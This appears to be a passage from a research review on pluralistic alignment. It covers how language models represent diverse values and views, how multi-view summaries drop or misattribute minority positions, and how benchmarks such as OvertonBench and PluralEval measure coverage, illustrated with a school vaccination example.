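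To test whether selecting relevant values helps, the researchers replaced the six relevant values with six random ones from the pool. Across six combining models and three aims, the relevant values did better in 16 of 18 comparisons. On average, they led by about 2 percentage points in coverage and 3 points in accuracy at following a named value. In the distributional tests, they reduced the average Jensen–Shannon distance from 0.272 to 0.226. The evidence for selection is weaker against a fixed set of the ten Schwartz values, where the relevant values did better in 12 comparisons, worse in 5 and tied in 1.

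The coverage gains come mostly from steering toward meaningful values and only slightly from picking the most relevant ones. Replacing every direction v with a random vector, while keeping the rest of the pipeline, lowered coverage by 11 to 18 points with LLaMA3-8B as the steered model.

VISPA took 6.6 seconds per question to score the 31 values on an ordinary processor, and another 37 seconds with LLaMA2-7B or 46 seconds with LLaMA3-8B to write the six comments in separate runs. That is several times as long as personas and community models took, though the experiments used different hardware. But VISPA doesn't require fine-tuning a language model, and adding a value requires only new text pairs, a new direction and a setting for its strength.

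### Views missing from the responses

Neither selecting nor mixing can restore a view that is missing from all the responses. For mixing, the reason is that the probability of any answer lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the individual responses produced:

min dᵢ(y) ≤ d(y) ≤ max dᵢ(y).

If the combining model gives C at most 5% for every response, no set of weights will raise C above 5%, even though 20% of the parents choose it.

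Six different values or personas can still produce the same answer. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, six personas, including a libertarian, a healthcare executive and an environmental philosopher, all answer "Very big problem" to a question about HIV/AIDS and other infectious diseases. However these personas are weighted, their mixture will probably assign little probability to the milder answers that some respondents chose. VISPA has the same difficulty. For "Wearing a mask to protect others from a virus", it selected security, benevolence, commonsense morality, achievement, conformity and universalism, and all six comments supported masks. It did not select self-direction or individualism. The wording may be partly responsible, since an entailment model will tend to favor values that the text already suggests.

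A larger pool of values does not solve the problem if the selection step rarely uses the added values. If VISPA picked six of its 31 values at random, each would appear for about 19% of questions. In the coverage tests, ubuntu, a southern African ethic of shared humanity, appeared for 0.7%, face for 0.8% and spirituality for 2.5%, although Confucianism appeared for 22%. In the distributional tests, ubuntu never appeared, while truthfulness appeared for 89% of questions. Some of the rarely selected values may be irrelevant to most of the questions, but a designer who adds a value to represent a neglected group should still check how often the system selects it.

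### Whether the responses represent real people

Suppose the pool does contain a response labelled with a group's name. The label may still produce a poor likeness of the group. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a plausible synthetic persona is not equivalent to a respondent whom somebody sampled, and that generating many personas does not show how common each one is. They also separate responding to a label from representing the group it names. Let P₀ be the model's answers without a label, P_a its answers with the label and P_G the group's real answers. The improvement is

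Δ = D(P₀, P_G) − D(P_a, P_G),

where D is a measure of the difference between distributions. Suppose that 40% of religious parents would require the vaccine. An unlabelled model says yes 60% of the time, and the same model says yes 10% of the time when told to answer as a religious parent. The label moved the answers in the right direction but too far. The error grew from 20 to 30 percentage points, so Δ is −0.10.

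Exaggerating a group's distinctive views in this way is called *caricature*, and the opposite error, making groups too similar, is called *flattening*. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured both. For each survey question, they averaged the countries' answer distributions and calculated how far each country was from that average, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance). The mean over countries and questions is the cultural divergence, or CD. Their measure compares simulated respondents with real ones:

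CDP = CD of the simulated answers / CD of the human answers.

A CDP of 100% means that simulated countries differ as much as real ones. A lower score indicates flattening, and a higher one indicates caricature. Suppose 70% of parents in one town and 30% in another would require vaccination. If the simulated shares are 60% and 40%, the CDP is 24%. If they are 90% and 10%, it is 484%. In the first case, the simulated gap is half the real one, but the CDP is only about a quarter of 100% because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap.

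Chae and colleagues had four open models answer questions from the World Values Survey and a personality test, with 300 simulated respondents per country for each method. When the prompt gave only the respondent's country of birth and residence, the CDP ranged from 184% to 501%. With detailed personas, which combined demographic, personality, belief and lifestyle attributes, it ranged from 14% to 59%. The CDP scales with the square of the gaps between countries, so the country-only prompts made those gaps roughly 1.4 to 2.2 times their real size, while the detailed personas shrank them to about 40% to 80% of their real size.

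The usual accuracy scores did not reflect the flattening. Detailed personas came closest to the human distributions in six of eight comparisons, yet they flattened the differences between countries most in all eight. To see why, the researchers replaced every country's answers in the real survey data with the international average. This erased all differences between countries, but the resulting error was only 9.3% of the models' typical error on the values survey and 2.3% on the personality test. The models' other errors were much larger, so losing every national difference barely affected the score.

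These results do not prove that detail causes flattening. The researchers drew the personas' attributes from a fixed list without regard to country, so a simulated Kenyan and a simulated German could receive the same mix of beliefs. Drawing attributes from each country's own data might preserve more of the difference between countries. The CDP also does not measure direction, so it could stay at 100% even if two countries swapped positions around the average.

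Prompts that name a society can understate the differences between societies as well as exaggerate them. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), every model estimated less variation between societies than a survey had measured. Prompts in local languages removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall, but in a further test with four societies and four languages, the extra variation was more accurate in only two of the models. The task may explain why the country-only results were different. A model that plays one citizen 300 times may keep giving the same answer, which makes its simulated country look more uniform and more distinctive than the real one.

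*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that fine-tuning on cultural data improved cultural alignment but substantially reduced diversity and pushed models toward majority preferences. A community model could therefore represent its community's majority well but leave out dissenters.

### Value profiles and observed judgments

Critics of demographic labels have proposed describing people by their values instead, and inferring those values from judgments they have made. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) tests this approach. One language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a value profile, a short description of the values that would explain them. A second model uses the profile to predict other ratings by that person, which the first model has not seen. The paper compares these predictions with those made from demographics, from the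 past ratings themselves, and from no information about the person.

They measured the information in each description by how much it reduced the average prediction error. The error for one rating is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. Suppose the model gives a parent's actual answer a probability of 0.4 with no information about the parent, 0.6 with a profile, and 0.7 with the parent's past ratings instead. The profile reduces the error by 0.41 and the ratings reduce it by 0.56, so the profile keeps about 72% of the information in the ratings.

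On the four largest datasets, profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the information in past ratings. Demographics generally added little, except on OpinionQA, a survey of American opinions, where political affiliation was a strong predictor and demographics predicted better than the profiles. In one of the four datasets, the "raters" were written values, rights and duties rather than people, so only three of the results concern individuals.

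Profiles can also reveal groups that demographic categories miss. Sorensen and colleagues sorted people by whichever of a few profiles best predicted their ratings. For judgments of whether a chatbot's replies were toxic, two groups kept 60% of the information in past ratings, and when people were sorted into four groups, the groups cut across demographic lines almost evenly. For the American survey, two groups kept 51% and largely matched the divide between liberals and conservatives. A party label is a reasonable substitute for a profile on some political questions, but demographic labels may not work as well elsewhere.

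This suggests a better way to choose the responses. The school could ask parents to judge related questions, group the parents by the profiles that predict their judgments, and generate one response per group. It would then have a count of the parents each response represents, which neither VISPA's values nor invented personas can provide. But the grouping would depend on the questions asked, so it would still miss the parent who wants a free clinic if every question were about rules.

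The profiles are still guesses, and different values can explain the same ratings. A parent who rejects every proposed requirement might care about religious freedom or distrust the school. People may also not want a system to infer their values, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting them edit their profiles or write their own. Their experiments predicted multiple-choice ratings, so they do not show that a written comment based on a profile would express a person's view faithfully. The researchers leave whether people feel their profiles represent them to future work.

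## Summarising the responses into one answer

*Modular Pluralism* summarises its six comments by putting them into one prompt with the question. The combining model L then writes the answer, y = L(x | m₁, …, m₆). Zhong and colleagues summarise their comments in the same way, as do Zheng and colleagues.

*Modular Pluralism* prompts L to comment on the situation "with the help of the following passages". The prompt contains no instruction to include every passage, keep conflicting views apart or indicate who holds them. The final answer has the same limit as each comment, 512 tokens (words or word fragments), so L may have to shrink the comments to a sixth of their combined length.

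### A good summary and a bad one

Suppose L reads the three comments on school vaccination from the start of the report. A good summary would be:

> People who put protecting others first would require vaccination for every pupil, because an unvaccinated pupil puts classmates at risk. People who put personal autonomy first would not require it, because they think medical decisions about a child belong to the family. Others would require vaccination but exempt pupils with a medical reason and consider other exemption requests individually.

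A bad one would be:

> Most people agree that vaccination matters and that schools should balance safety with families' concerns. Doctors recommend a flexible policy with exemptions for those who need them.

The bad summary reads just as smoothly, but a school that relied on it would never learn that some people want no requirement at all. It would also believe in an agreement, and in a recommendation from doctors, that none of the comments mentioned. Summaries of disagreement can go wrong in at least five ways:

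| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped minority view | Option C is missing | Look for each comment's position in the summary |
| Bland middle | "Balance safety with families' concerns" replaces A and C | Ask whether a reader could tell that the comments conflict |
| Lost attribution | Supporters of autonomy seem to want a requirement | Reconstruct each group's position from the summary alone |
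| Invented content | "Doctors recommend a flexible policy" | Trace each sentence back to a comment |
| Order effect | C disappears only when its comment comes second | Shuffle the comments and summarise again |

### How much of the comments reaches the answer

*Modular Pluralism* used an entailment model to compare every comment with every sentence of the final answer. The paper counted a comment as reflected if it implied at least one sentence, and a sentence as new if no comment implied it. On average, the answers reflected 51.2% of the comments, or about three of the six, and 33.8% of the answers' sentences were new.

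Comments from the social media communities scored higher than those from the news communities, at 57.7% against 44.7%. The researchers suggest that views from social media are more distinctive. They found no significant bias against left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning communities. The stronger combining models, Llama-3-8B and ChatGPT, reflected more of the comments but also added more material that was not in them.

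The combining model can improve an answer by adding material that isn't in the comments. In a published example about putting an injured animal out of its misery, all six comments accepted euthanasia in at least some cases, and the model added that some people think humans have no right to decide when an animal's life should end. In an example about taking down the website 4chan, however, the answer omitted one proposal to let the relevant authorities decide under established legal procedures and another for online communities to make themselves safer. It also included a warning about growing polarisation, which none of the comments had mentioned, and didn't attribute any argument to a community.

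The entailment test can overstate how well a summary reflects the comments. A comment counts as reflected if it implies even one sentence of the summary, so it can pass even if the summary omits its main argument. For example, the comment about protecting others implies "Some pupils cannot have the vaccine", but a summary with only that sentence would omit the comment's argument for a requirement.

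The test can also make a summary look worse than it is. "Some people would require vaccination, while others would leave it to families" is a faithful summary of two comments, but the test would count it as new because each comment contains only one of the views, so neither implies the whole sentence. Good summaries often contrast views this way, so some of the 33.8% is probably accurate summarising. Neither percentage measures whether the answer attributes views correctly or gives them fair emphasis.

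The results of such tests also depend heavily on the entailment model. In a related test, the researchers measured how many values from a reference list appeared in the final answers. With ChatGPT as the combining model, coverage was 29% according to one entailment model and 55% according to another. Whether ChatGPT did better or worse than a model without alignment training also depended on the entailment model.

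*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) tested several automatic measures on summaries with known errors. Annotators marked the key points in political articles, and the researchers built 370 article–summary pairs by leaving out some points and inserting false ones. *Coverage* was the share of an article's key points that the summary included, and *faithfulness* was the share of the summary's points that were genuine.

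SummaC, a measure based on entailment, had almost no rank correlation with true coverage (0.03) or true faithfulness (−0.02). Entailment can still work, since MiniCheck, another entailment-based checker, reached 0.58 for faithfulness. Language models prompted to grade the summaries did best, at about 0.71 for both qualities. But the prompted grader picked the more faithful of two summaries of the same article only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while MiniCheck did so 75% of the time. A specialised checker is therefore probably the better choice for comparing two summaries of the same comments.

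Ri and colleagues also used graders to improve the summaries. They had a model write nine candidates and kept the one with the highest grade. This worked better than having models debate the summary or revise it repeatedly, both of which improved only slightly on a single attempt. Each summary covered one political side, so the method still needs testing on summaries that must cover several.

### Minority views and false agreement

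Researchers have studied this problem more in public consultations, where it occurs on a larger scale. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that minority viewpoints are often under-represented both in models' training data and in the summaries that models write.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured the second effect. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 4,500 other people judge summaries of them. They trained a scoring model on these judgments and used it to rate summaries written by 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1. One rating measured how well a summary represented a given person's opinion.

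The researchers gathered 1,000 more opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether they thought they differed from most Americans. Every model represented the self-described minority less well than it represented everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07.

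The researchers repeated the comparison with opinions that software had identified as unusual. The average gaps were 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result. However, the scoring model's correlation with human judgments was only about 0.48. Many self-described minority opinions were also hesitant, and a summary may represent vague opinions poorly whether or not they are popular.

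When a combining model reads six comments that each express a different view, no view gains an advantage by repetition. But the comments often overlap. If five support a vaccination requirement and one does not, that one is as easy to overlook as a minority opinion in a consultation.

Summaries can also hide a disagreement by replacing it with a compromise. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, studied this with film reviews. About 40% of the films in their data had directly opposed verdicts on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the pacing. When they left language models to reconcile the reviews while writing the summary, GPT-5 and Qwen-14B did reasonably well, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse.

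Their alternative is to settle the content before any writing begins. A language model first extracts each critic's verdict on seven aspects of the film. An algorithm then considers every possible overall description ω and chooses the one with the smallest total distance from the critics' verdicts K₁, …, Kₙ:

D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ)),

where d measures how far ω is from one critic and f combines the distances. Finally, a language model turns the chosen description into prose. With this method, weaker models handled disagreement about as well as stronger ones.

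The choice of f determines whether the answer reflects a minority's view. Suppose seven critics like a film's pacing and three dislike it. If f adds up the distances, "good pacing" has a total of 3 and "bad pacing" a total of 7, so the algorithm chooses "good" and omits the view of the three dissenters. If f takes the largest single distance, the two descriptions tie at 1. The method averages ties, so the result is "mixed", which shows that the critics disagree but not that they split 7–3.

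Neither version would produce a good summary for the school, because a single merged verdict cannot set out three policies. But a pluralistic system could borrow the idea of settling the content before writing the summary. A program could list each distinct position, the reason for it and who holds it, and the combining model would then only have to write a sentence or two for each entry. This would make omissions easy to spot.

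### Attribution and order

Common measures of summary quality barely lower a summary's score when it attributes views to the wrong people. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, illustrate this with a debate in which John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste, and Ringo prefers pastries. They scored several summaries with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts. A faithful summary scored 0.79, one that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72, and a correct paraphrase scored only 0.62.

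Their solution is to test each speaker separately. A language model reads only the summary and reconstructs what each speaker contributed, and BERTScore compares each reconstruction with the original speech. The swapped summary now scores 0.50, below the paraphrase (0.56) and the faithful summary (0.77). The same test would suit a pluralistic system, provided its summaries name the groups or values behind each view.

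Cunningham and colleagues applied this test to 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Five models produced 2,000 summaries. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best, while two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured those at the end and often ignored the middle entirely. GPT-5 showed the weakest effect. Because different models favoured different ends of the same debates, the pattern can't be explained entirely by early speakers making more important speeches, though that may contribute.

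Asking the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not significantly reduce the effect, but summarising in stages helped. The model first summarised each speech under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then summarised all the positions together, all the arguments together and so on, and finally combined these summaries into one text. For Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers' fitted equations predict that summarising the debate in one step gives a fidelity score of about 0.46 for the first speech and 0.17 for one in the middle. With the staged method, the predicted scores are about 0.38 and 0.26, so the gap narrowed partly because the score for the first speech fell.

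The staged method did not remove every bias. Speakers from left-of-centre parties still fared better, mainly because the summaries omitted less of what they said. The Claude models also represented speeches in languages other than English less faithfully, even when they worked from official English translations.

By contrast, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful effect of order. The two results are compatible if order matters most when each contribution is distinct and needs its own attribution. In a consultation, many people make the same point, so a model that neglects the middle of the list can still find that point elsewhere. Six comments from different perspectives are more like the parliamentary debate, although much shorter. Shuffling them and summarising again would show whether a particular system is sensitive to order.

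### Putting several values into one response

Some methods skip the separate comments and prompt one model to express several values at once. Listing the values in the prompt often works poorly because the model neglects some of them. *PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by searching for a better instruction without changing the model.

In theory, the best instruction is the one that maximises a quantity called *total correlation*. Total correlation measures how much several things overlap in the information they carry. For values v₁, …, v_K, a question x, a response y and an instruction e, Jiang and colleagues write it as

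TC = I(v₁; y | x) + … + I(v_K; y | x) − I(V; y | x),

where V is the whole set of values and I measures how much the response reveals about them under the instruction e. Suppose a response carries one bit of information about each of two values. If the two bits are entirely separate, the response carries two bits about the pair, and the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If half a bit is common to both, it carries 1.5 bits about the pair, and the total correlation is 0.5. The quantity is therefore high when the response is informative about every value and the same content serves several of them. For the school, "We require vaccination, and a nurse will meet any family with concerns" expresses both protection and respect for families.

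Nobody can calculate this quantity exactly for a language model, so PICACO approximates it. GPT-4o-mini estimates how well a response reflects each value, and a second measure penalises responses that merely copy the wording of the example texts. PICACO adds the logarithms of the estimates, which favours balanced responses. A response with estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 for two values gets ln 0.9 + ln 0.1 = −2.4, while one with 0.5 for both scores higher, at −1.4.

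The search then alternates between two steps for up to ten rounds, using 50 practice questions:

1. The model answers each question under the current instruction. PICACO keeps the ten answers that best reflect the values without copying the examples.
2. The model proposes new instructions. PICACO keeps the one that makes those good answers most likely, while penalising instructions that encourage copying.

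The final instruction works for new questions without another search. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 800 questions for each set of values, with GPT-4o grading the answers from 1 to 5. The Confucian set consisted of benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, and the liberal set of universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the model, the average grades were:

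| Method | Confucian values (4) | Liberal values (4) | Helpful and harmless (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 3.41 | 2.66 | 3.89 |
| Values listed in the prompt | 3.31 | 2.73 | 4.08 |
| *Modular Pluralism* | 3.57 | 3.04 | 4.25 |
| PICACO | 3.79 | 3.14 | 4.26 |

Listing the Confucian values lowered the grade. PICACO beat *Modular Pluralism* in nine of ten comparisons across GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.01 to 0.32 points. That comparison somewhat favours PICACO, because it tunes its instruction to the target values, while community models learn from whatever their communities wrote. On Llama-3.1-8B, a handwritten prompt with examples scored higher than PICACO for both the Confucian and the liberal values.

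Jiang and colleagues also found that some answers scored well on each value even though they only named the values and added generic remarks. They therefore lowered the grades of irrelevant answers on the Confucian and liberal sets.

### When values conflict too much

The grades tended to fall as Jiang and colleagues increased the number of values from two to eight. They call it "implausible" for one response to embody all ten of Schwartz's basic values, which conflict to some extent, and they designed PICACO mainly for values that do not conflict. In a few examples with opposing pairs, such as tradition and hedonism, PICACO's answers combined the two thoughtfully, but there are too few examples to tell how often this works.

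Whether a conflict between values is too severe for a single answer depends on whether the answer has to describe the values or follow them. An answer can describe as many conflicting values as its length allows. To follow them all, it must make a recommendation that every value permits. If Sₖ is the set of recommendations that value k permits, then the sets S₁, …, S_K must have at least one member in common.

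Suppose that in the school's case, protecting others permits A or B, and personal autonomy permits B or C. Then B, a requirement with exemptions, satisfies both. If instead protecting others permits only A and autonomy permits only C, no policy satisfies both, and a better instruction cannot change that. The model should then describe the two positions separately.

Even if every parent would accept B, an answer that recommends only B doesn't summarise their views, because it leaves out that half of them would rather have A and a fifth would rather have C. PICACO therefore suits a user who wants one piece of advice that respects several of their own values, such as a parent who cares about both tradition and independence. Separate responses and a careful summary are safer for a question that divides a community, because the reader needs to know about the disagreement.

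## Testing whether one answer covers the views people hold

Comparing a summary with the comments it is based on cannot reveal a view that all the comments lack. To find such gaps, researchers need a list of views drawn from people and a way to decide whether an answer expresses each one.

### Coverage and validity

Let H be the reference set, meaning the views on a question that people hold or consider defensible, and let M be the set of views in the model's answer. Wu and Bodhwani define

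coverage = |H ∩ M| / |H|  and  validity = |H ∩ M| / |M|,

where the vertical bars mean "the number of views in" and H ∩ M contains the views that appear in both sets. Researchers who study search engines call the same quantities recall and precision.

Suppose the school's reference set consists of A (require vaccination), B (require it with exemptions) and C (no requirement), and three chatbots answer as follows:

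| Views in the answer | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| A, B and C | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| A, B, C, and three policies that no parent supports, such as vaccinating pupils in secret | 3/3 | 3/6 |

The third answer has the same coverage as the second and higher coverage than the first, even though half of the policies it lists have no support from any parent. Listing more views never lowers coverage, so training a model for coverage alone would produce very long lists. Validity penalises answers that include views nobody holds. Some researchers combine the two measures into one number, F1 = 2 × coverage × validity / (coverage + validity), which is 0.80, 1.00 and 0.67 for the three answers.

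Wu and Bodhwani add that an evaluator has to merge paraphrases before counting. An answer that states A in three different wordings and adds one unsupported policy has a validity of 3/4 if the wordings are counted separately, but 1/2 if they are counted as one view. Validity is also accurate only if the reference set is complete. If the survey missed the parent who wants a free clinic, an answer that mentions the clinic will lose points even though that parent holds the view.

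Neither measure records how much attention a view gets. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) examined this in models' reasoning about clinical cases, using weights based on physicians' responses. The models averaged 0.85 for mentioning the relevant values but only 0.62 for the emphasis they gave them.

### How OvertonBench works

The most direct way to test coverage is to ask people whether an answer represents them. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,208 English-speaking Americans who resembled the national population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions in their benchmark, OvertonBench, 15 concern political issues such as tariffs and the death penalty, and the rest concern subjects such as religion, family and relationships.

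Each participant received three questions at random. For each one, they

1. wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters;
2. read answers from eight language models and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each answer represented their perspective;
3. voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements, mostly by other participants.

This produced 28,992 ratings, with about 60 people per question.

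An algorithm adapted from Polis, a system for large public consultations, groups people who voted alike, and each group counts as one distinct view, so no language model is needed to judge whether two statements mean the same thing. The algorithm sets the number of groups for each question by trying many settings and keeping the one that separates the groups best.

The groups appear to be meaningful. Participants agreed with 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and disagreed with 6%. For statements from other groups, they agreed with 49% and disagreed with 38%. But the boundaries between groups are blurry. The average score on a standard measure of separation was 0.38, where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and 0 means overlapping groups.

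A view counts as covered if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented". If a question has K views and r̄ₖ is the average rating from the holders of view k, then

coverage = (1/K) × (number of views with r̄ₖ ≥ 4).

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. A weighted version adds up the shares of participants who hold the covered views, so omitting a rare view lowers the score less than omitting a common one. OvertonBench does not measure validity, so adding unsupported views to an answer lowers the score only if the additions make readers feel less well represented.

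One question asks whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The votes produced six views, including one held by about 61% of participants, who wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and one held by about 5%, who accepted some regulation but affirmed the right to own guns. An answer that covers only these two views scores 2/6 = 0.33 unweighted and 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66 weighted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues present this example as hypothetical, but it matches the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini. The other seven models scored zero on both measures.

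The unweighted score counts all groups equally, even tiny ones. On the question about gay conversion therapy, the published scores imply that 61 people took part and that two of the 13 views accounted for 50 of them, leaving 11 groups of one. An answer that covers only the two larger groups scores 2/13, or 0.15, even if it satisfies 82% of the participants. OvertonBench also does not test whether anyone else finds these views reasonable, so its reference set is closer to "every view in the sample" than to the Overton window. The weighted score is a better guide when a question has many groups of one, although it gives little credit for covering minorities.

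### How the models scored

The eight models were GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemma 3 from Google, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. These scores adjust for the difficulty of the questions, except in the last three rows:

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Highest (DeepSeek V3) | 0.417 | 0.530 |
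| Lowest (Gemma 3) | 0.350 | 0.429 |
| Views that at least one of the eight models covered | 0.687 | 0.768 |
| Baseline: exactly one view per question | 0.169 | – |
| Baseline: only the largest view per question | – | 0.524 |

On average, every model covered more than one view per question, but none covered half of the views. Most differences between the models were not statistically significant. On the unweighted score, only Gemma 3 differed reliably from the average.

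The pooled score of 0.687 is encouraging for systems that combine several responses. The models evidently cover different views, so a text that drew on all eight answers might cover far more than any one of them. However, Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not have people rate such a text. Someone who felt represented by a full answer might feel less so if a summary reduced their view to a sentence. The combined text would also still miss the 31% of views that no model covered.

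The ranking also depends on the subject, so a developer who tests models on only one subject could choose the wrong model for another. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest unweighted score (0.358) and DeepSeek V3 the lowest (0.219). On the other questions, DeepSeek V3 had the highest score (0.492) and o4-mini was second from last (0.395).

The choice of 4 as the threshold matters less. Thresholds from 3.6 to 3.9 kept the same three models at the top, though they typically reversed the order of about 5 of the 28 pairs.

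Nobody knows how high a score is realistic. The maximum is 1.0, but people who share a view may disagree about whether an answer represents it, so even an excellent answer might score well below that. A fairer standard would be the score participants give to answers by skilled human writers who were asked to cover all the views.

### Why most models fall below the largest-view baseline

A model that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have a weighted score of 0.524. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, by a small margin. The other seven models seem to often leave out the most common opinion in the country, which would be strange for systems trained on averaged preferences.

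Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups contain more varied ratings, which makes the threshold harder to reach. Suppose, for example, that each person, whatever their view, gives an answer 5 points with probability 30%, 4 with 30%, 3 with 25%, 2 with 10% and 1 with 5%. The expected rating is 3.7. A group of one reaches the threshold if its only member gives a 4 or a 5, which happens 60% of the time. A group of 40 has to average 4, which happens only about 5% of the time because the high and low ratings largely cancel out. The answer would therefore cover most groups of one and almost no groups of 40, even though its expected rating is the same in both.

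Across all models and questions, larger groups gave slightly higher average ratings (a correlation of 0.25), which also supports this explanation because it shows that the models were not neglecting popular views in favour of rare ones. The seven answers about gun control probably mentioned stricter laws, but in a way that left many supporters feeling only partly represented, perhaps because they gave the opposing arguments as much space.

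A low OvertonScore shows that people who hold some views did not, on average, feel well represented by the answer. This is a stricter test than whether the answer includes those views, so a low score does not prove that they are missing. A developer needs to know whether a view is missing or poorly described, because the two problems require different fixes.

### Coverage and perceived neutrality

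A neutral answer need not cover many views, even though people who want chatbots to be fair often ask for neutrality. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with those of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), who had Americans compare pairs of answers and judge their political slant. Seven models and 15 questions appeared in both studies. The correlation between perceived neutrality and coverage was −0.41, so models that people saw as more neutral tended to cover fewer views. o4-mini ranked as the second most slanted model in the slant study but had the best coverage on these questions.

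A plausible reason is that a vague, centrist answer offends nobody but represents few people, while an answer that spells out several positions gives readers more to object to. But the correlation is based on only seven models. If neutrality and coverage were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear about a third of the time. The result is good evidence that a model can do well on one without doing well on the other, as o4-mini does, but weak evidence that improving one tends to harm the other.

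### PluralEval

Recruiting participants for every new question is expensive, so Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, took their reference sets from about 1,200 existing threads in three Reddit forums, on economics, politics and personal conduct. Their method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single opinions, groups similar opinions, and summarises each group as one view. A language model then judges which of these views appear in an answer. PluralEval reports validity as well as coverage, so it can detect the padded list that OvertonBench would miss.

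Mundada and colleagues prompt the model for a set number of opinions in one list, for example ten. This tests whether a model can name the views on request, but a model that passes could still give a one-sided answer to a user who simply asks the question. One of the paper's reviewers raised a related concern, and the researchers left ordinary single answers to future work.

Their main finding is that coverage fell when the prompt included the user's own belief, as the models left out opposing views. The models also became worse at judging which views were popular. In one check, GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two views from the forum on personal conduct. It was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt expressed a belief. In the school's case, a parent who begins with "I think the rule is an outrage" might see fewer of the other parents' views than one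 who asks neutrally, and get a less accurate idea of which views are common.

PluralEval has two weaknesses that OvertonBench avoids. Its reference population is the users of three Reddit forums, who differ from the general public. The paper also doesn't show that people find higher-scoring answers more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues say that raters would have to know all the views in a discussion to judge how pluralistic an answer is. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking each person only about their own view.

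### Coverage across many pieces of writing

The reference set need not be a list of opinions. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured how much of the range of human writing a model can reach. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a point in space so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They then chose a radius ε, the median distance from a human text to its 15th-nearest human neighbour. From this they calculated two shares:

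- *LLM coverage* is the share of human texts that have at least one model text within ε.
- *In-boundary rate* is the share of model texts that have at least one human text within ε.

Coverage is the share of human answers that are close to at least one of the model's answers. The in-boundary rate measures validity as the share of the model's answers that are close to at least one human answer. In the paper's illustration, four people suggest uses for a rope: "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model suggests "lasso cattle", "create a swing" and "use it as a lash". The model's lasso answer is close to two of the human answers and its swing answer matches a third, so its coverage is 3/4. Two of the model's three answers are close to a human one, so its in-boundary rate is 2/3.

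Yang and colleagues tested five open models on three tasks. They also measured how well a second, equally large sample of human texts covered the first, which OvertonBench has no equivalent for. The temperature in this table is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are:

| Task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 | Human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.208 | 0.495 | 0.889 |
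| Ten unrelated words | 0.220 | 0.552 | 0.894 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.399 | 0.534 | 0.885 |

Raising the temperature increased coverage, but more of the texts fell outside the human range. For the rope, the in-boundary rate dropped from 0.971 to 0.917, which is still above the human sample's 0.900. Human responses often have no close neighbour in a limited reference set, so a validity below 1 does not always indicate a fault.

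The models did worst on unusual texts, with their coverage falling further behind the human sample's near the edge of the human range than near its centre. Adding more models to a pool brought diminishing gains, and the pool never reached the coverage of a single human sample. Systems that obtain their value-conditioned responses from different models may therefore still miss unusual views, because those models may all miss the same ones. The five models had at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models might do better, although size made no consistent difference among these five.

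Closeness in this space is only a rough sign of similarity. Two people and two language models examined 600 pairs of neighbouring texts. For the rope, they judged 77% of the pairs that counted as covered to be clearly similar, compared with 23% of the other pairs. For events in the fan fiction, the figures were 32% and 11%. The method would need care with contested questions, because embedding models can place opposing views close together, such as "schools should require vaccination" and "schools should not require vaccination".

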